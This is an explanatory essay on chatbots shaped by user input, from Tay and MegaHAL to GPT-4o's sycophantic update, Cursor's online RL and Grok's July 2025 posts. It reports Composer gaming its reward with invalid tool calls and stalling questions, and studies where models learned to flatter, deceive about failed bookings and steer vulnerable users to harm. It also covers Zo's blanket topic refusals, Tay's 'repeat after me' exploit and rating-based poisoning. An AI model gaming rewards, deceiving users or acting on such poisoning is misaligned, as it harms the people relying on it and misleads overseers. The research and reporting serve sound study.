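Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". The 4chan instructions support his claim that the attack was coordinated. But the attack consisted of asking Tay to repeat something, which a tester might have tried early on. Thomas blamed poor quality control for leaving the repeat command in.

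In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that all learning software has the sort of vulnerability seen in Tay, and that it was not a single oversight. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Because developers cannot know what it will do after the public has changed it, they argue, developers should expect bad behaviour even if they can't predict which kind, and "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". In 2011 they had said they would rather such programs were "boringly predictable".

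They proposed that developers begin a chatbot's learning in a controlled environment, get outside review like that for university experiments on people, be open about what they don't know, and do more testing and filtering before release. At a minimum, they wrote, people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay for its first 24 hours to keep the offensive tweets from the public. Attackers would then not have known whether they had succeeded.

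Having people review every tweet would have been practical. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per tweet, 96,000 tweets would have taken about 267 hours, or 17 people working throughout Tay's 16 hours online. Replies would have been slower and the work unpleasant, but Microsoft could easily have paid for it. Checking a day of Cleverbot's input at the same speed would have taken at least 40 times as long.

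The argument fits the tweets that Tay composed better than the ones users dictated. A command that repeats the user's words does not change as the bot learns, so ordinary testing can find it. Thomas's complaint about quality control therefore explains the most notorious tweets more convincingly than a general theory of learning software does. Miller and colleagues have a strong case about the other tweets, and the history of earlier bots makes it stronger than they realised.

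Miller and colleagues wrote that learning software that interacts with the public was not widely used and that good practice was still at an early stage. But Cleverbot was already storing and filtering millions of interactions a day, Thai ministers had complained in 2012 about insults that users had taught SimSimi, and Wallace had long refused to let the public teach A.L.I.C.E. directly. Miller and colleagues cite none of these bots. Microsoft, however, must have known something about SimSimi, which had partly inspired its own Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce.

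Mitsuku apparently survived the same kind of attack. Lauren Kunze, the head of Pandorabots, the company behind the bot, said that trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt it and had failed. She explained that Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a person had to approve anything before it reached other users (Mind Matters, 2018). Kunze was advertising her company's product and gave no dates. Still, the method was Wallace's and had existed for two decades.

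Hammond listed similar fixes that others had suggested for Tay, such as a word list, a limit on learning from any single user, and a ban on using learned material in public tweets. The ban would have confined learned insults to private messages, which fewer people would see. None of these fixes would have stopped users from dictating tweets through the repeat command unless Microsoft had applied them to that command too. Hammond himself wanted Tay to detect when someone was manipulating it, and to name the user who had taught it each "fact". He thought embarrassment would deter people, which seems optimistic given that 4chan's members were anonymous.

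Even without predicting 4chan's thread, Microsoft should have expected that some of the public would type abuse and enjoy seeing it come back, because this had happened to nearly every learning chatbot before Tay. Other parts of the attack were harder to predict from the old bots. There is no good evidence that an organised group ever retrained Cleverbot on purpose, and most of MegaHAL's abuse came from people amusing themselves one at a time. Twitter also gave Tay's attackers a far larger audience than a website or an IRC channel could.

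### What XiaoIce suggested

Microsoft had released XiaoIce in China in 2014, and Lee wrote in his apology that some 40 million people were using it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots* collects some of the press coverage that compared XiaoIce with Tay. Young Chinese people confided in XiaoIce after losing a job or a partner, and some told it that they loved it. This gave Microsoft some reason to expect that the public would treat Tay well.

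Peter Bright of Ars Technica suggested, as an intuition, that censorship had protected XiaoIce. Chinese platforms delete forbidden posts and can close the accounts of people who write them, so users were more careful and some material never reached the bot. Nobody could have taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, he wrote, because the messages would have disappeared. Political censorship would not explain why XiaoIce also avoided crude sexual talk, and Microsoft's own removal of inappropriate message pairs may have mattered as much. XiaoIce did not avoid trouble entirely, since Tencent withdrew it from QQ in 2017 after users posted political remarks that they attributed to it.

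XiaoIce's 40 million users gave Microsoft little evidence about the risk in the United States. If the platforms or Microsoft's filters had removed the abuse, XiaoIce had never had to handle the kind of messages that Tay failed to handle. Microsoft's user studies had a similar weakness, because people who volunteer for a company's study mostly behave well. Even when Chkroun and Azaria's later experiment invited people to be malicious, few were.

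### Zo and Lee Luda

In December 2016 Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, which changed the subject when users raised sensitive topics, including politics and the Middle East, according to The Hustle's *Why, though?*. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin complained in Quartz that this made Zo worse than Tay. Mind Matters quotes her as saying that Zo's replies allowed "no gray area" and were "nothing but a series of overly cautious 1s and 0s".

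She had a point about how topic blocking affects ordinary users. A filter that reacts to the words "Middle East" would treat a user who says everyone there is a terrorist the same as one who says her grandmother lives there. The second user would be given the impression that her family is an inappropriate subject. Still, calling this worse than Holocaust denial is an exaggeration, and Microsoft had an obvious reason to prefer a bot that annoyed people to one that attracted bad publicity.

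Topic blocking also let through prejudice on subjects that seemed harmless. In a test by other researchers, a user typed "Women exaggerate problems they have at work", which contains no slur or politician's name, and Zo answered "Heck women:(".

In December 2020, the company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, and withdrew it the following month. Scatter Lab had built Luda from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps for relationship advice. Some of Luda's replies contained personal details from those messages, and South Korea's data protection regulator fined the company in 2021.

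MegaHAL and SimSimi had also exposed personal details, but the people who typed them knew they were using a chatbot, whereas the couples in Luda's data had been writing to each other. Because the couples' messages were part of Luda's starting text, preventing the bot from learning after its release would not have protected them. Luda's users also got it to make offensive remarks, as Tay's had.

### The "Tay effect"

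Researchers soon used Tay's name for a general kind of failure. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) described three ways a chatbot's replies can do harm.

| Name | What the bot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator (Tay) effect | Produces harmful content itself | Tay's tweet about hating feminists |
| Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect | Agrees with harmful content, or answers it badly | Zo's "Heck women:(" |
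| Impostor effect | Gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation | An assistant mishandles a question about alcohol and painkillers |

The definition of the Tay effect doesn't mention learning from users, so it applies equally to a bot whose developers wrote an insult, one that learned it from Twitter and one that absorbed it from a training set. Dinan and colleagues even include a bot that read out a news headline saying that Santa Claus was dead, which could upset a child. The term is useful for testing a bot, since a tester can check its replies without knowing where they came from, but it is less useful for fixing one.

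The tweets that users dictated to Tay fit the category named after the bot rather poorly, because the users supplied the harmful content. Dinan and colleagues named the yea-sayer effect after ELIZA because Weizenbaum's program would "parrot back patterns of what users just said". By that description, the tweets Tay posted after a user wrote "repeat after me" fit the yea-sayer effect at least as well.

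The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls Tay one of the first and best-known examples of a chatbot that generates harmful content. Tay is certainly the best known, but an earlier chatbot, MegaHAL, was already offending its visitors by 1998.

Dinan and colleagues also explain why filtering training data only partly solves the problem. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately when users abused it. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but can be offensive after an abusive message, so removing offensive sentences leaves it in the training data.

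### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, invited the American public to talk to an experimental chatbot, BlenderBot 3, so that the company could collect their conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The chatbot could search the internet and had a long-term memory. Users could mark each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3*, and Meta planned to train the bot on the data it collected and share it with other researchers.

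Within days of its release, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Meyer reports in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (2022) that it also claimed to be a Christian and a plumber, and called Meta's chief executive both "a very smart man" and "too creepy and manipulative".

Unlike Tay, Meta's chatbot can't have learned its offensive replies or contradictions from that weekend's visitors. Meta collected conversations first and used them for training later, so a troll could not change what the next visitor read that day. The offensive replies must have come from the chatbot's earlier training, from web pages it found or from the conversation it was having. Its contradictions resemble Jabberwacky's and probably also come from text written by many people.

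Meta also left the bot online. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the replies "painful" but said public demonstrations were necessary and Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Meyer thought this was fair, and noted how much attitudes had changed since Microsoft withdrew Tay. Meta had warned users that the bot could be offensive, much as Cleverbot's website had.

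Users or Meta's checks flagged 0.16% of early replies as unfriendly or inappropriate, according to The Decoder's *Blenderbot 3*. If conversations averaged ten replies, about 1.6% of them would have contained a flagged reply, or roughly 1,100 of the first 70,000 conversations. Even that low rate could have given users many examples to share. The true number may be higher, because people who enjoy provoking a bot have little reason to report its replies.

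### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta still had to decide which conversations to learn from. Crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of human messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of the sample) to be rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to identify the people who sent such messages.

Their main experiment used simulated users, who each supplied about ten messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained a small language model on 200 of these messages to recognise unsafe text, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

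To find suspicious labels, they divided the training messages into several parts. For each part, they trained a model on the others and used it to predict that part's labels. A message was suspect if the user's label differed from the prediction. The simplest method removed suspect messages individually. Another removed all messages from any user whose labels differed from the predictions too often, and a third did both.

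A gentler method gave each message a score:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

Trust is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the message itself. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a 60% chance of being right. If the same user's other labels average 90%, the message scores 0.75. If they average 20%, it scores 0.40 and may fall below the threshold for keeping it, so the same message can be kept from one user and discarded from another.

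The table shows how often the finished model was wrong. The test gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Helpers only | With ordinary trolls | With "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
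| Remove all troll data, using the right answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Considering the user as well as the message helped a lot against ordinary trolls. Removing all of a user's data was too crude on its own, because even trolls labelled some messages correctly. Kevin Lenzo's infobot script had similarly reversed every change made under one nickname, but Lenzo had to identify the vandal himself.

Every method failed against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only unsafe messages, written so that the abuse was hard to spot, and labelled them all safe. Filtering mostly gave worse results than keeping every message, because the model that checked the messages had been trained on data from the same trolls and had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. When it removed suspect messages one by one, it found only 12% of the trolls' bad examples, and 71% of the messages it removed were not among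 them.

This failure matters most for learning chatbots, because they receive no labels. Jabberwacky and MegaHAL in effect treated whatever people typed as acceptable to say, unless a filter blocked it. Ju and colleagues make the same point about their data from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, in which every troll's message counts as "safe" by default.

They got around this by using a safety model they had already trained on other data. They tested it on 527 messages from 81 conversations, with three crowdworkers judging each message. Considering a user's other messages again identified trolls better than judging each message alone. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, since an ambiguous remark is easier to interpret when the same user has also sent obscene ones. The study did not test what happens when a bot trains on filtered conversations, talks to the public and trains again,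 so it can't show whether mistakes would accumulate.

Meta later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations and feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that human judges rated it better than BlenderBot 3, though conversations with both still had problems. The researchers also foresaw that as models overtake the average person at more tasks, ordinary users would become less able to correct them, a difficulty Carpenter never had with Jabberwacky.

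## Training language models on user conversations and ratings

Meta saved BlenderBot 3's conversations and trained on them later, and the makers of today's large chatbots do much the same. After releasing a language model, the developer normally doesn't change its weights, which are the numbers that determine what it writes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights don't change when a user tells the chatbot it did a good job. According to the article, this is a good thing, because bad actors could otherwise easily make the model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably gradually undo its original training. The chatbot can still use the user's feedback in the same conversation, and a memory feature may carry it into later ones.

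### From one release to the next

OpenAI described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Staff then run automated tests, chat with the new version themselves and try it on a small number of users. By the time it published this account, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year.

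Users contribute conversations as well as ratings. ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless users opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Before training, the company tries to reduce the personal information in these conversations.

Operators of learning chatbots had already used most of these controls. Fixed weights are a form of freezing, which MegaHAL's 2018 rewrite offered as a single command. A filtered collection of conversations resembles Cleverbot's active data set. Google's reviewers have a role similar to Richard Wallace's botmaster. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they read some of the conversations people have with Gemini, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models.

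Testing is more useful on a frozen model than on one that learns as it talks. Microsoft stress-tested Tay before its release, but if Tay was learning from Twitter, people were talking to a different program that evening from the one Microsoft had tested. If a developer tests a language model and then doesn't change its weights, the public at least gets the version that was tested.

Freezing a model still has its old drawbacks. When a user corrects a deployed system, the correction rarely affects anything beyond that incident, according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* A frozen model also keeps whatever it has already learned. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, and Anthropic promises to leave deleted conversations out of future training, but that doesn't change the models it has already trained. Removing one conversation from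 those models would be harder than removing a sentence from MegaHAL's tables, where the operator could subtract the sentence's counts.

Developers probably arrived at these controls separately. Training a large model takes a lot of computing and works on big batches of examples, so keeping the weights fixed between releases is the easy option whether or not a company knows about Tay. Existor trained its 2015 neural network on a saved copy of Cleverbot's conversations, not on live chat. Researchers knew about Tay, since Dinan and colleagues named a type of failure after it, but OpenAI's account of its process mentions no earlier chatbot. Transformer's warning about racism is a good reason to keep weights fixed, but it isn't evidence of why developers first did so.

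### What users say and what they reward

Cleverbot could store a user's line, such as "I'm giving up my job to breed newts", and later say it to a stranger. A model that learns from ratings can be changed by users without ever repeating their words. If it replies to the same line by calling the decision brave, and the user clicks thumbs-up, training makes similar replies more likely. The next person with a doubtful plan may then get more encouragement than they should.

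Copying users' messages and training on their ratings both cause drift, but they can push a chatbot in opposite directions. Jabberwacky picked up accusations and denials because its users typed them. Ratings can make a model more agreeable than any of its users, because many people like being flattered by a chatbot, though few flatter one all day. Word filters built for copied language are little help against flattery, since a reply such as "What a brave decision" contains no word to block. Drift from ratings is also harder to trace. SimSimi's operator could look up who had taught it a reply, but a slightly warmer tone may come from thousands of ratings that each had little effect.

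A product can have both problems, because developers train on the text of conversations too.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a version of GPT-4o that flattered them. By the company's account, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of ChatGPT users at the time as 500 million a week. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

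The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believed that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift towards flattery, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

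OpenAI published this early assessment four days after the rollback began, and it includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The ratings were probably one of several causes, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed. In its first statement, the company had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI missed the problem in testing. The automated tests had good results, but none of those required before a release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The same kind of signal had helped train the model, so a model that had become better at getting thumbs-up clicks was likely to do well. The operators of older bots never had to think about this overlap. Some staff who chatted with the model thought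 it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

Microsoft could blame a coordinated group for Tay's tweets, but nobody had attacked ChatGPT. The users who clicked thumbs-up on its flattering answers were presumably sincere. Methods like those of Ju and colleagues, which look for users whose labels disagree with a model trained on everyone else's, would not have flagged these users.

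Restoring an earlier version was much like using MegaHAL's "load" command, and it had the same drawback, because users also lost any improvements in the update. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trial users liked the model.

### Training on ratings from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model could go much further to get good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then had the new version talk to the simulated users again. The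 conversations had 128,000 different openings across four kinds of situation.

| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
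| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although in most of these situations the model had shown very little of it at the start. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

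In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most users reward sensible advice and only a small share reward bad advice. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98% properly. The descriptions usually hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the result held without that hint.

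Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem, because the model scored about the same on them as before training. Testers could get a rude reply from Cleverbot by being rude, but to expose this model's behavior they would have to know which kind of person to imitate.

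The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it raised the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Then they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the model stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this, much as Jabberwacky's filters missed hostile messages that contained no swearing.

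The researchers designed simulated users to reward the wrong things, so the experiment doesn't show how often real ratings would have this effect. They also call their setup for risky choices unrealistic. The experiment does show that ratings can do this even when users intend no harm. If a user thanks a chatbot for a booking without knowing that it failed, that honest rating rewards the wrong behavior.

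### One user's ratings

A malicious user has less control over a model that learns from ratings than over SimSimi, because the model writes the answers and the user can only rate them. Developers have also assumed that one person's ratings will have little effect among everyone else's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could still change what a model tells other people through prompts and ratings. Such an attack is a form of poisoning, which means giving a system input intended to make it behave badly towards others.

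They worked mainly with Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters. In the basic experiment, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 10% from a simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. They then asked the model about the attacker's subject without using any of the attacker's prompts.

One subject was an invented animal, the wag. On questions with two options, the model chose the false statement that wags exist 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. A rate of 51% is no better than guessing, so that version had removed the model's correct belief without reliably replacing it. The rate for false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed these changes.

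The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. About 100 were enough to have a clear effect on the financial questions, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary ratings. The researchers suggest that the ordinary ratings didn't cancel the malicious ones because they were about other subjects. Similarly, MegaHAL's starting text didn't dilute what users typed about subjects it didn't cover.

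The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it would in a normal chat. On wags and financial news, it went back to its original answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were malicious. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. After the basic attack, 60% of the programs the model wrote in response to the test questions skipped a security check. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

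The paper describes the effect under a second common training method as comparable, but its figures are only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free answers. The researchers also had no access to commercial systems, which may discard suspicious ratings or limit how much one account can contribute. They contacted the major providers about the problem. For now, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a large number of users alone for protection, but it doesn't show that one person could change ChatGPT's answers.

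### Terms for training on consumer chats

Most developers of large chatbots train them on users' conversations unless users opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to do this by default. The researchers had to read 28 documents to determine that, according to Stanford University (2025). Some of the companies kept conversations indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's conversations in their training data.

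A year later, Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations by default. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok as collecting conversations to improve their answers. The same six appear in Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, which reported that in some cases users had no meaningful way to opt out. In July 2026 Google extended the practice beyond its chatbot, saying it would train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

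Until August 2025, Anthropic was an exception because it trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change to training on chats unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, and existing users did have to choose to continue using Claude. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

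The three companies with the most detailed terms treat ratings differently from ordinary chat.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that controls training | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Model Improvement" | "Keep Activity" |
| What a rating adds when the setting is off | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The feedback and up to 24 hours of chats |
| Private mode left out of training | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

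If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer, the company may still train on that conversation. This rule appears in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and in Anthropic's and Google's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' conversations by default.

These companies take more care with personal details than the early operators did. According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic unlinks conversations from users' accounts before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. But privacy conflicts with protection against poisoning. Safebot and Kevin Lenzo's infobot script both relied on records of who had taught what. Anthropic promises in *Is my data used for model training?* not to combine a user's feedback with their other conversations. This protects the user's privacy, but it may make it harder to notice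 that a hundred unusual ratings came from one person.

### Products that update within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has gone back to something much closer to live learning. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the feature was handling over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. They wrote that Cursor could release a new version, record which suggestions people accepted and be ready to train again within one and a half to two hours, while most other developers released a new model only every few months.

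The reward has to discourage bad suggestions as well as encourage good ones. In a simplified version, Cursor gives 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and nothing if the model stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty, it would do best by showing suggestions constantly. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer useless ones to ignore.

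By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that writes and edits whole pieces of code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. They turn users' reactions into rewards, use those to adjust the model's weights, and test the new version before releasing it. In a trial, edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

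Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing the work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one for reading files. The model learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later the model began asking users questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

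Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating less likely to succeed, because people who are trying to get something done will complain. That is plausible for code, where failures are often visible, but less convincing for conversation, where the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o seemed to like it. Neither of Cursor's accounts describes a defence against users who deliberately give misleading feedback, though accepting bad code so that the model learns to suggest it to others would be tedious.

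Frequent releases also make slow drift harder to catch. With a release every five hours, Composer could change 144 times in 30 days. If each version changed the frequency of some behavior by a tenth of a percentage point in the same direction, comparing it with the previous version would show almost no difference, but the total change after a month would be about 14 points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the drift, as would the kind of monitoring that caught the fall in editing.

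Other companies sell continual learning to businesses. Morph offers a model that trains on one organisation's traffic and improves every week, and it releases new weights only if they do better on that customer's tests. A startup called Trajectory adapts open models to particular products and logs where they fall short, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*. Each model learns from only one customer's data, so abuse aimed at one company's model should not affect another's. But one of Trajectory's customers is Decagon, which builds customer support agents. Members of the public type to these agents, and if their conversations help retrain an agent, what one person types could again affect what it tells the next.

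## User text that changes a language model's answers without training

A language model can pick up its user's words while its weights stay fixed. Before each answer, the model reads its context, which contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the product adds, such as stored memories or posts it has looked up. It then calculates how likely each next word is, given that text. If a user keeps calling drizzle "mizzle", that word becomes more likely in the replies. In a new conversation, the model goes back to "drizzle" if its context doesn't include "mizzle".

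*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents this change in a model's answers as a shift from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is a question, y is an answer, c is the text that has built up in the context, and ∅ means no such text. The model is the same in both cases. Cleverbot kept a user's line in its database, but a language model with fixed weights needs the text in its context each time.

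| Where the text is | Who can add to it | Whose answers it affects | How long it lasts | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early bot's shared store | Anyone who talks to the bot | Everyone's | Until the operator removes it | The operator deletes it or reloads an older copy |
| The current conversation | The user, and the writers of any files or pages the user brings in | That user's | Until the conversation ends | The user starts a new one |
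| Stored memory | The product, mainly from what the user types | That user's | Across conversations, often until the user deletes it | The user deletes the memory, and sometimes the old chat too |
| Posts and pages the model looks up | Anyone who can post there | Those of anyone whose question leads the model to them | As long as the text is online and the product retrieves it | The site deletes it, or the company stops retrieving it |

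Posts that a model looks up are the closest to the old shared store, because strangers write them and they can affect anybody.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers people on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that it also claimed that having a Jewish surname made somebody likelier to post hateful material. Several hours later, X took down some of what Grok had posted.

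xAI apologised that weekend and blamed an update to software "upstream" of the bot, which it had installed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The Post Millennial quotes the company as saying that this had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions". One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The update was active for 16 hours and left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included, according to the statement printed by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI said that the fault was independent of the language model itself and that it had removed the old code.

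By this account, the company's instructions and the public's posts both contributed. The posts alone cannot explain the timing, since X had plenty of extremist posts before 7 July. xAI says it changed the instructions that night. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In its apology, xAI blamed old code, but it had deliberately pushed Grok in a similar direction only days earlier.

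Czopek thought that Grok's training had probably played a role too. The Decoder was also sceptical of the apology, noting that xAI publishes Grok's instructions but very little about its training data. xAI may be right that the model did not change that night, but the model still had to be capable of writing such posts, and outsiders can't tell how much its training contributed.

The episode resembles Tay's in some ways. Both bots posted publicly on the same platform, where anybody could write text that might reach them, and Tay was also online for about 16 hours. But xAI's explanation doesn't require a coordinated attack. It refers to existing posts, many of which people had presumably written for each other, as the users of net.singles had before Mark V. Shaney reused their words. There is also no sign that Microsoft had told Tay to be offensive.

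Grok was also simpler to repair than MegaHAL. If xAI's account is correct, removing the code was enough because the posts had not changed Grok's weights, whereas turning off MegaHAL's learning left old insults in its tables. But that day's posts had still affected Grok's answers, even though its weights were fixed.

### Long conversations

A language model picks up some of its user's style during a chat. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models take over one speaker's lines in existing dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and texts by English learners, then compared the results with the original lines. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the humans had. In 62.5% of the combinations, they matched the length of the previous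 line more closely than the humans had.

Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally copied less, although they repeated names more. The main comparison was with the line just before, so the result is closer to ELIZA repeating its user's words than to drift.

A model's stated opinion can change over several turns. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 five-turn conversations with ten models. The model ended with its starting position in only 31.5% of the conversations, and in 26.6% it went from neutrality or refusal to agreeing with the claim under discussion. When the simulated user had an opinion and asked directly for the model's view, the model moved towards the user's opinion in 51.0% of conversations. The figure was 36.3% with indirect questions, but there the models had often conceded the user's arguments in their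 first reply, so measuring only movement would make the more agreeable models look steadier.

Geng and colleagues compared the answers models gave before and after debating another model or reading a long text. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. The stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation got longer.

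Models changed some of their answers after only reading text, without anyone arguing with them. After reading up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its answers on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Changing an answer to a moral dilemma is not necessarily a fault, since a good argument should influence the model, but the change is harder to defend when the first answer was correct.

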